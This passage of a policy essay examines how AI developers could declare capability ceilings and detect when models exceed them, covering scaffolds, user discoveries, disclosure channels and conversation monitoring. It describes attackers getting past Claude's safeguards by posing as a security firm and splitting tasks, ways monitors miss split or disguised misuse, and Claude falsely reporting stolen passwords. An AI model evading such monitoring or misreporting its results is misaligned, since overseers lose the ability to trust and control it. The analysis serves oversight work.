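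Training in one scaffold can also make a model much worse in others. Thangarajah and colleagues tested open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, including two that other groups had trained on examples from the OpenHands scaffold. One scored 53% in OpenHands and 8% in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the model's commands. The other fell from 50% to 20% in a minimal scaffold. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the scaffold they had trained in, and 19% to 28% in a different one.

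If a developer trains a model in its own software, outsiders may be less able to improve on the developer's results, but an independent tester without that software could badly underestimate the model. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 40% with their version of Anthropic's tool-calling method, nine points less than with the original. Anthropic hadn't disclosed how the original worked. Independent testers therefore need access to the developer's software as well as the model.

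### What the declaration has to fix

The sample declaration allowed "public scaffolds" and $200 of computing per attempt. It should name the scaffolds and their versions, list the permitted tools, and specify whether the scaffold may call other models. Otherwise an outsider could have a stronger model do the planning and attribute the result to the weaker one.

A budget means little unless the scaffolds are also named, because the accuracy it buys can depend heavily on the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost, and found that some scaffolds reached the same accuracy as others for about a hundredth of the price. At that ratio, $200 spent with the better scaffold would match $20,000 spent with the worse one. They recommend that anyone measuring a model's maximum ability run several scaffolds and take the best result.

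The declaration also has to define an attempt as everything the scaffold does before it submits one answer, including any runs it discards. In PI, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task, so a $200 attempt could include 42 runs. If each independent run had a 2% chance of success and the scaffold could recognise a success, the attempt would succeed 57% of the time, so a single $4.66 run isn't enough to test the declaration.

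The developer could declare a second ceiling for attackers with more money, such as a success rate below 5% with a budget of $10,000 per task and as many retries as that buys. Testing the model on 59 tasks would then cost at most $590,000 in computing.

### How much margin to leave

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without requiring testers to do all of that elicitation. Under the guidelines, testers use the best available scaffold and read every failed run. If the model refused or software crashed, they treat the failure as "spurious" and either fix it or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, they try to improve its performance on practice tasks, but any such failures in the final test still count as failures.

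The testers would then declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their safety margin was sufficient. Ideally another team would try to prove them wrong. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", but later comparisons allow a rough estimate of the margin.

Percentage points are a poor unit for carrying a gain over from high success rates to low ones. Adding 28 points to a success rate of 1% would give a ceiling of 29%, which is too high to be much use as a warning. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are easier to carry over.

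| Model and test | Change of scaffold | Success rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA level 2 | ReAct to planner, actor and rater | 56% to 84% | 4.1 |
| The same, with errors as failures | The same | 56% to 70% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold to best public one | 33% to 62% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Terminal-Bench 4 | OpenHands to DeepSeek Harness | 3% to 10% | 3.2 |
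| Claude Opus 4.5, LOCA-bench | ReAct to Anthropic's tool calling | 34% to 49% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Code to OpenHands | 49% to 57% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | Codex to PI | 56% to 60% | 1.2 |

The DeepSeek result is the most relevant to a 5% ceiling, because the model scored below 5% in one scaffold and above it in another. It is also the weakest statistically, since it compares two solved tasks with six. Choosing the best scaffold after seeing the scores exaggerates all these gaps somewhat.

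A developer that has tested with only one simple scaffold should probably allow for the odds of success rising by a factor of four or five. One that has tried its own software and several public scaffolds could perhaps allow for a factor of two. At low success rates, multiplying the odds is almost the same as multiplying the rate, so a developer whose tests support a limit of 1% could declare 5% and expect the model to stay within that limit under most new scaffolds. That margin doesn't allow for extra attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts.

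A multiplier also doesn't help if the model failed the tests for a trivial reason. The open-weight model that scored 8% in OpenCode scored 53% in OpenHands, which raised its odds of success about 12-fold. Someone checking the failed OpenCode runs would have seen that most contained no command OpenCode could read.

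## Capabilities found by users and outside testers

A developer can leave a margin for better scaffolds only on tasks it has thought to test, and users will try many others. Suppose one person in 10,000 would think of asking a model to do a particular thing. A team of 100 testers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a million users will include about 100 of them.

Users also have rare expertise, and data that developers never see, such as a company's private source code. Developers look mainly for dangers they already fear, while the public includes people with other motives, such as chess players, amateur codebreakers, burglars and jealous ex-partners. But a surprising discovery doesn't always contradict what the developer declared, and none of four prominent discoveries since 2023 clearly broke a declared limit.

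### Chess, 2023

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. That day, a user posted that it could play chess well. OpenAI doesn't appear to have mentioned chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) describes the model as designed just to write English text.

Carlini tested the model by giving it the written record of a chess game in progress, under a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model then predicted the next piece of text, which was usually a good move. Carlini connected it to Lichess, a free chess site, so that anyone could play against it. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. It also solved many puzzles taken from real games, but did only half as well when Carlini replaced the game's record with a bizarre sequence of moves leading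 to the same position.

The ability was therefore easy to miss with the wrong prompt or the wrong model. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* originally estimated ChatGPT's Elo rating at around 1000, roughly beginner level. A correction at the top of the post puts GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000, the level of a good club player. GPT-4, a more capable model in most respects, couldn't finish a game against Carlini without a few illegal moves, so a developer who judged GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by GPT-4's play would have badly underestimated it.

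GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's ability to play chess may have surprised OpenAI less than its users. Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only by players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games, someone at OpenAI had chosen them. This was a case of an unmentioned ability rather than a model exceeding its intended capabilities, and testers might have tried chess before release if OpenAI had listed its specialised training material.

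### Locating photographs, 2025

OpenAI released its model o3 on 16 April 2025, and within days users were uploading photographs to find out where they were taken. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an example in OpenAI's own announcement seems to have started the craze.

Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street-level images, ran one of the more careful checks. Willison (2025) reports that o3 narrowly beat Patterson over five rounds. It made the better guess in only two of them, but those guesses were close enough to win on points. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the data attached to some images. The model flagged that one set pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture showed coffee country in the Andes. Five rounds are too few to rank o3 against human players but enough to confirm that it could do the task.

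The obvious worry was that stalkers could use o3 to find people. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that, as a safeguard, it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. OpenAI didn't deny the capability or set a limit on it.

TechCrunch also found that the ability wasn't new. *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports that the older GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. GPT-4o had been on sale for eleven months by then, so the ability was available long before the public noticed it. A regulator that withdrew o3 because of the craze would have left users with a model that was nearly as good at the same thing. Anyone judging a newly discovered ability should therefore first check whether older models have it too.

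### Historical ciphers, 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September 2026. The overview covers hacking, jailbreaks and the model's behaviour in workplace software, but not old ciphers.

By mid-October, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, had used Astra to decode a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church supplied a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. Astra transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks that normally take two kinds of specialist.

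Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, according to *'Mixed feelings'* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Church spent some evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Some of them used Anthropic's models, so the ability wasn't unique to Astra.

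OpenAI hadn't mentioned this ability either. If it had declared that Astra couldn't solve ciphers that had defeated human experts, solving the letter might have seemed to exceed that limit, but even that is doubtful. Church pointed out that many such ciphers go unstudied because historians have more important problems to work on. A codebreaker without digital tools might have needed only weeks. The 217 years the letter went unsolved are therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and deciphering Napoleon's correspondence doesn't give anyone access to modern bank accounts.

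### A simulated company network, 2026

OpenAI had declared much more about Astra's hacking ability. Before release, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating under its safety framework. Two days before release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
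- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 1 December 2026, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and within weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's, the UK's AI Security Institute published both models' results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The test measured whether a model could find and use a way into a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The designers hadn't planted a way in.

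GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost of its runs was $168.

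The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Because those safeguards were off, the runs don't test OpenAI's claim that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks.

The results support OpenAI's rating, particularly the second condition. The first condition concerns many real systems, which one simulated network can't represent. The outcome surprised the institute, which had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

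The Critical rating sets a minimum level of capability and no maximum, so no result could have exceeded it. If OpenAI had instead declared that GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't break into a well-defended company network with $1,000 of computing, the institute would have had strong evidence that the model exceeded its declared capabilities. OpenAI could still have disputed that evidence because of the setup error, or because all the successes came on one network.

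Outside testers can also find where a model still fails. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. OpenAI could have used that category to declare a maximum capability as well as a minimum.

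### Reporting a discovery

A user who finds a dangerous ability needs to report it to someone who can act on it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also be useful to defenders. The proposal adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public.

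The person who finds a capability might work for the developer, a testing organisation such as METR, or a government, or might be an unaffiliated researcher. They use a standard form to send evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines for developers' reports and mention a US law that gives companies 72 hours to report certain cyberattacks.

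The coordinator then sorts the reports, checks that each is in the right category and passes the serious ones to defenders. A report about hacking might go to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and one about biological weapons might go to the health department. Defenders verify the finding and decide what to do. They might ask the developer to restrict access, order tests of similar models to see how common the ability is, or use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. Testing similar models would have caught the problem with GPT-4o and photographs.

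O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one of them prevents a serious attack on a power grid. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest giving known experts and companies an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This is a sensible way to manage many reports, but it would have given lower priority to most of the people who publicised the chess, photograph and cipher abilities, because they were hobbyists.

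In the paper's main example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the finding, and the company tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

The defenders in this story have a full year and a model nobody else can use. The scheme works only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Once a model is on public sale, many attackers can already use it, so everyone's safety depends on keeping the ability secret until the developer restricts access, or indefinitely if the model is open-weight.

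### Channels that exist in 2026

The US doesn't appear to have created the coordinator. In 2024 the Commerce Department was collecting some capability reports from developers under an executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two months later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers part of the coordinator's job for those companies, but the public can't use it.

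Users can report what they find directly to developers. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new findings about Astra's safeguards, and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Developers also offer bounties. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first vetted researcher to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. This bounty paid only for getting past safeguards, so someone who found that GPT-5 was unexpectedly good at a task it never refused would have earned nothing.

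A capability bounty would instead pay the first person to get a model past its declared ceiling. No leading developer appears to offer one. Without a precise declaration, the developer and the claimant would argue about what counted. If the ceiling were a 5% success rate, the rule could require ten successes on 100 fresh tasks. At $200 per task, a claimant might spend $20,000 on computing to win a $25,000 prize, so the developer would have to offer more or supply the computing. It would also have to keep the tasks secret until the test, so that claimants couldn't build a scaffold around the answers.

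Government institutes can run tests that ordinary users can't. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023, and developers sometimes give it versions without safeguards. It can't order a company to withdraw a model, but it can alert people who need to prepare. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This is close to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted, with the institute as finder and the centre as both coordinator and defender, except that everyone learned of the results at about the same time.

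### Silence, mistakes and publicity

Some finders will never report anything. A criminal or spy agency that gets a model to break into company networks has every reason to keep the method private. Honest finders also have reasons not to report. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who prompts a model into working out nuclear secrets might be breaking US secrecy laws, and that the only way to prove a model can design an illegal drug may be to make the drug. Companies fear leaks of trade secrets, terms of service may restrict testing, and many employees have signed non-disclosure agreements. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious risks, but it doesn't protect customers who report them.

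Other discoveries will turn out to be wrong. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, September 2026) noted a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The first commenter linked to a document that claimed to refute it. Whoever is right, the solution is hard to check because the cipher is only two lines long, and several keys may each turn a short cipher into readable text. If a cipher simply replaces each letter of English with another, a codebreaker needs about 28 letters before only one sensible solution is likely, and more complicated ciphers require more. Tomokiyo had much more to check in Church's two dozen lines.

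Luck can also make a model appear to exceed its declared limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% success rate, and a hundred groups each run 100 tasks on a model whose true rate is exactly 5%. About three groups will see ten or more successes by chance, and those three are the most likely to publish. If someone else repeats the test on fresh tasks, the chance that such a model reaches ten successes both times is less than one in a thousand. A bounty program should therefore pay only after a repeat test confirms the result.

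Testers' mistakes can also hide abilities. Carlini's chess model once seemed about to make an illegal move after an opponent castled, because Carlini's software had left out a space in the text it sent the model. A less careful tester might have recorded the model as unable to follow the rules.

Publishing a model's dangerous ability shows attackers where to look. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who discover such abilities may publish them too early if they have no reporting channel they trust. Letting more outsiders test a model increases the risk of a leak, but it also makes it more likely that someone finds the problem before a criminal does.

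People who discover a capability can reduce the danger by publishing the result without the method. This works best when the method is difficult, as with a complicated scaffold for breaking into networks. Withholding the method would have done little in o3's case, because anyone who heard that it could work out where a photograph was taken only had to upload one and ask.

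## How a developer can detect exceedances in use

Some people who discover a dangerous capability will never report it, so the developer also has to look for exceedances itself. It can repeat its own tests, have software review conversations, study patterns of use, and investigate suspicious accounts. Conversations can show that a model succeeded at a task, but they rarely show how often it fails at the same task with the same tools. The developer therefore still has to run a test to check a declared success rate, and it can use what it learns from customers mainly to choose which test to run.

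The EU's Code of Practice makes this search a continuing duty for developers who sign it. Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gather information about a released model's capabilities, tendencies, available tools and effects. They use it to check whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether its Model Report needs updating. The measure lists eleven example methods, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers have to take the list into account, but the measure doesn't set a minimum share of problems they must catch.

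Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They don't have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

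### Repeating the release tests

To repeat a release test, a developer needs the released model, a version of it that doesn't refuse requests, new tasks from the declared family and the best scaffolds now available. The developer doesn't need customer data. The test produces a new success rate that the developer can compare directly with the declaration. It will miss abilities outside the declared family and abilities that depend on a scaffold the testers don't have.

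OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, which is a good reason to repeat tests. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The EU code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points that the developer chooses and justifies. Those points might depend on the time since the last test, the computing power the model uses to answer, or the tools it can reach. A popular new scaffold should also prompt a test.

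Testing on a fixed schedule can lead to rushed tests or long gaps between them. Anthropic used to test its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic (2026) also records that some of those tests left out basic techniques, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. Anthropic was probably right to choose better tests over more frequent ones, but a scaffold that appears the week after a test could then go untried for almost six months.

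Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The policy requires evidence about each model's capabilities, but not necessarily new tests.

The EU code has a similar gap. Developers must update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged. But a developer relying on this exception would have to test the model again to be confident that customers aren't getting more out of it. OpenAI words the exception more loosely and considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't "materially" changed.

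Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A model whose true success rate is exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of seeming to exceed a 5% limit in one set of 100 tasks, but about a 29% chance of doing so at least once in a year of monthly tests. The developer therefore needs to confirm a bad result with a repeat test before acting on it, just as it does with an outsider's claim. At $200 per task, the monthly tests would cost $240,000 a year in computing and use up 1,200 new expert tasks.

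### Automated review of conversations

Developers already use software to look for misuse in conversations. It scans what the user and the model wrote, including any commands the model ran, and flags sessions that look dangerous. OpenAI lists classifiers, other automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools for monitoring released models, but its framework doesn't include error rates for any of them.

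To find exceedances, monitoring software has to determine whether the model completed a task from the declared family, whoever asked for it. A monitor for misuse doesn't necessarily do this. A criminal who asks a model to break into a bank is misusing it even if the model fails, but the failed attempt isn't an exceedance. If the bank's own security team asks and the model succeeds, that may be an exceedance even though nobody misused the model.

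Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms when exceedances are rare. Suppose a developer declares that its model can't do a certain task at all. Customers hold 10 million sessions in a week, and the model does the task in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will find 90 exceedances and raise 99,999 false alarms, so only about one in 1,100 flagged sessions contains an exceedance. If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged session, checking a week's worth will take more than 200 people working full time.

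A second stage of review makes the problem manageable. In October 2024, Anthropic described a planned system in which a small, cheap model scans the content and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis. People would handle the cases that needed human judgment. Suppose the stronger model also catches 90% of the real cases it sees and wrongly passes on 1% of the others:

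| After review by | Real exceedances still flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged sessions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap model | 90 | 99,999 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| The stronger model | 81 | 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

People could check the remaining 1,081 sessions in about 90 hours. The stronger model reads only about 1% of all sessions, so even if it cost a hundred times as much per session as the cheap model, it would only double the total cost.

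The second 1% may be too low, because sessions that the first model wrongly flags are often hard for the second to classify too. For example, a student practising on a deliberately vulnerable computer can produce a conversation that looks just like a real break-in. If the second model still flags 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 20,000 will be left, and only about one flagged session in 250 will be real.

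The stronger model also never receives the ten exceedances that the cheap one missed. The developer could make the cheap model more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of real cases but wrongly flags 5% of other sessions. The second stage would then end up with 89 real exceedances instead of 81, but 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

That is probably a bad tradeoff for checking a declaration. A developer trying to stop attackers wants to catch all of them, but one confirmed success disproves a claim that the model can't do something. A monitor with a much higher threshold for flagging might catch only 10% of real cases and wrongly flag one session in 10,000. Without a second stage, it would find about ten of the 100 exceedances and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If each exceedance had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of missing all 100 would be less than one in 30,000.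 But the chances aren't independent if the same group is behind all 100 sessions and has found a disguise that works.

### Patterns across many conversations

Developers can also learn from conversations in bulk without staff reading them. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises each conversation while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. A study OpenAI published in 2025 used automated classification of more than a million conversations to examine how people use ChatGPT.

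This kind of analysis can reveal uses that nobody thought to test. If the number of sessions about industrial control systems rises from 50 a week to 5,000, the developer has a reason to ask what those customers have found and to add such tasks to its tests. Grouping conversations can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in individual ones. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam with similar prompts, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

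A developer can learn little from the groups about whether the model succeeded. Clio also drops groups that are too small, since a description of a very rare conversation could identify the person who had it. This hides the conversations most likely to contain a new exceedance. In the example above, exceedances make up one session in 100,000, and if they concern different subjects, they may never form a group large enough to appear.

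### Investigating flagged accounts

Once a monitor has flagged an account, investigators can look at its history, the tools it connected, its payment details and other accounts that behave the same way. Leads can also come from other sources. OpenAI lists employees, users, regulators, the press, and activity on and off its platform as ways it may learn of a safety incident. If an investigation succeeds, the developer learns what the person was trying to do and how much the model contributed. The developer may also learn which prompts or scaffold produced the result, so that testers can reproduce it.

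Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of one case in November 2025. Two months earlier, it had detected a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned the accounts as it found them. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

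That would be strong evidence against a declaration that the model could do only a small part of an attack. It wouldn't disprove a declaration that the model couldn't break into a well-defended network "without human help", because people chose the targets and approved important steps. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Software that relied on the model's own reports of success would have recorded exceedances that never happened, so investigators need other evidence, such as command output or confirmation from the victim.

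Investigations are slow and start only after something raises suspicion. They are also more likely to reveal abilities that people use for crime. If a customer gets a model to do expert chemistry for a legitimate employer, the model may exceed its declared limit every day without giving anyone a reason to look at the account.

### Whether the monitored model is the declared one

A declaration applies to a particular model, but developers keep changing their products. Suppose a developer declares in March that its model can't do a task, retrains it in May and sees customers doing the task in June. If the March model could already do it, the testers missed the capability and the declaration was wrong from the start. If only the May version can, the developer may be able to fix the problem by restoring the March version. Changes can also hide an exceedance. If the developer tightens its classifiers,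 monitors will see fewer successes even though the underlying model is as capable as before.

The developer needs to record which version of the model answered in each session and what instructions, safeguards, tools and computing budget it had. The record doesn't have to include anything the customer wrote.

Outsiders can't check any of this at present. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as versions, change logs and safety evaluations. Scores averaged 44% of the available points, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. Seven companies publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one the company evaluated.

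OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a version labelled with a date in August 2025. Nothing public connects that date to the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the version customers use, by naming the exact version it had tested, but customers still have to trust the label. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were also the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

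One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall used only what outsiders can see, so a company with a low score may still keep good internal records. A regulator deciding on a recall would need to see those records. Better public labels are possible. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who notes the code can later check that the contents are identical.

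A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk by about a fifth. The audit tested bias, not capability, but a developer's declaration that identifies a model only by name can likewise miss changes in capability. Facchini recommends including a version record with every response and auditing a model again when it changes.

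Outside testers may also face contractual limits. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly ban it for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Measure 3.5 protects independent evaluators given access by a developer, but a researcher who buys access might not qualify. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest.

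They also propose three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change":

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters refusals or adds a dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
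| Component | The company changes the system's instructions, classifiers, tools, computing budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Any numerical thresholds in the proposal are only illustrative. The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has changed its own product. The capability trigger is harder, because someone has to test the model to know whether it applies. Companies could sensibly combine the two by running an inexpensive capability test after every important component change. They could still tune their models to do well on a fixed set of test prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

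All three triggers are set off by changes in the company's own system. None of them would apply if a customer built a better scaffold around an unchanged model, so the developer would still need to run scheduled tests and watch for new scaffolds.

### Uses a developer can't see

A developer can't monitor how people privately use an open-weight model on their own computers, but it can search public forums for reports of new abilities and test its own copy with the scaffolds people publish.

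Some customers of hosted models have a "zero data retention" agreement. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the provider analyses these customers' prompts and responses and then discards them. An automated monitor can still raise an alarm at the time, but investigators have no history to read afterwards. If somebody discovers a new jailbreak in June, the developer can't search May's conversations to see who had already used it.

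People can also divide a job between accounts. One account might ask for a list of the software running on a company's servers, another for help with faulty attack code, and a third for a convincing email to the company's staff. Each request could come from an ordinary programmer or office worker. Developers can look for shared payment details or similar wording, but a careful group can avoid both, or send each part of the job to a different developer's model. Those developers would then have to compare data to see the whole attack.

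*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But this assessment assumes that a cooperative company serves the model and that users have low to medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

### The privacy objection

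People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and companies give them source code and client records. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects privacy far more directly than monitoring how developers train models, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. The base-rate example strengthens this privacy objection, because with one stage of automated review, staff would read about 1,100 innocent sessions for every real exceedance they found. People who expect strangers to read their conversations may also stop asking for help they need.

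The developer can reduce the intrusion by having software do most of the reading. With the second stage, staff would see about 1,000 innocent sessions out of 10 million, or one in 10,000, instead of one in 100. The developer can also learn a lot from grouped summaries and from repeated tests, which don't involve customers. But software that reads every conversation is still surveillance, and a developer could later use it to look for other things. Reading conversations is also harder to justify for checking a declaration than for stopping an attack in progress, because the developer can find many exceedances by testing.

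Another answer is to let customers keep their own data. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a project to change its data retention for certain future models for safety reasons. It then required business customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. After objections, it designed a system that lets businesses store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

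CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, because a provider might discard prompts but keep metadata or safety signals.

Help Net Security reports that alerts in Anthropic's system go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. Even an honest customer has to staff the alert queue, recognise that the model has done something its developer thought impossible, and decide whether to tell the developer.

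## What drug safety monitoring teaches about reports from users

Anyone who discovers a surprising ability in a model, including customers who keep their own logs, has to decide whether to report it. Doctors and patients have faced a similar choice since the 1960s, when governments began collecting voluntary reports of suspected side effects. Such reporting is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. It has uncovered many dangers that trials missed, but often years late and with only a small fraction of cases reported.

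### From a report to a warning

Most trials are too small to reveal rare harms. The FDA has traditionally approved a drug on the evidence of at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients take it in its trials. There is a 74% chance that none of them will have liver failure. If a million people take the drug after approval, it will cause liver failure in about 100 of them. Trials also end too soon to catch harms that take years to develop.

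Governments set up reporting systems after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The Netherlands, the UK and Denmark were among the first, and the World Health Organization started an international programme, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused a reaction can report it without proof to a national agency or the manufacturer. In the US these reports are voluntary, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the FDA within 15 days.

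When agency staff find a signal in the reports, they read the individual cases, ask for missing details and compare the records of patients who did and didn't take the drug. They can also order a new study. Many drugs already have one under way, since the FDA required at least one later study for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved between 2009 and 2012 (*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*).

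If the danger seems real, the regulator can add a warning to the label, write to doctors, or name groups of patients who shouldn't take the drug. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) describes withdrawal as the step for the most serious cases.

### The proportional reporting ratio

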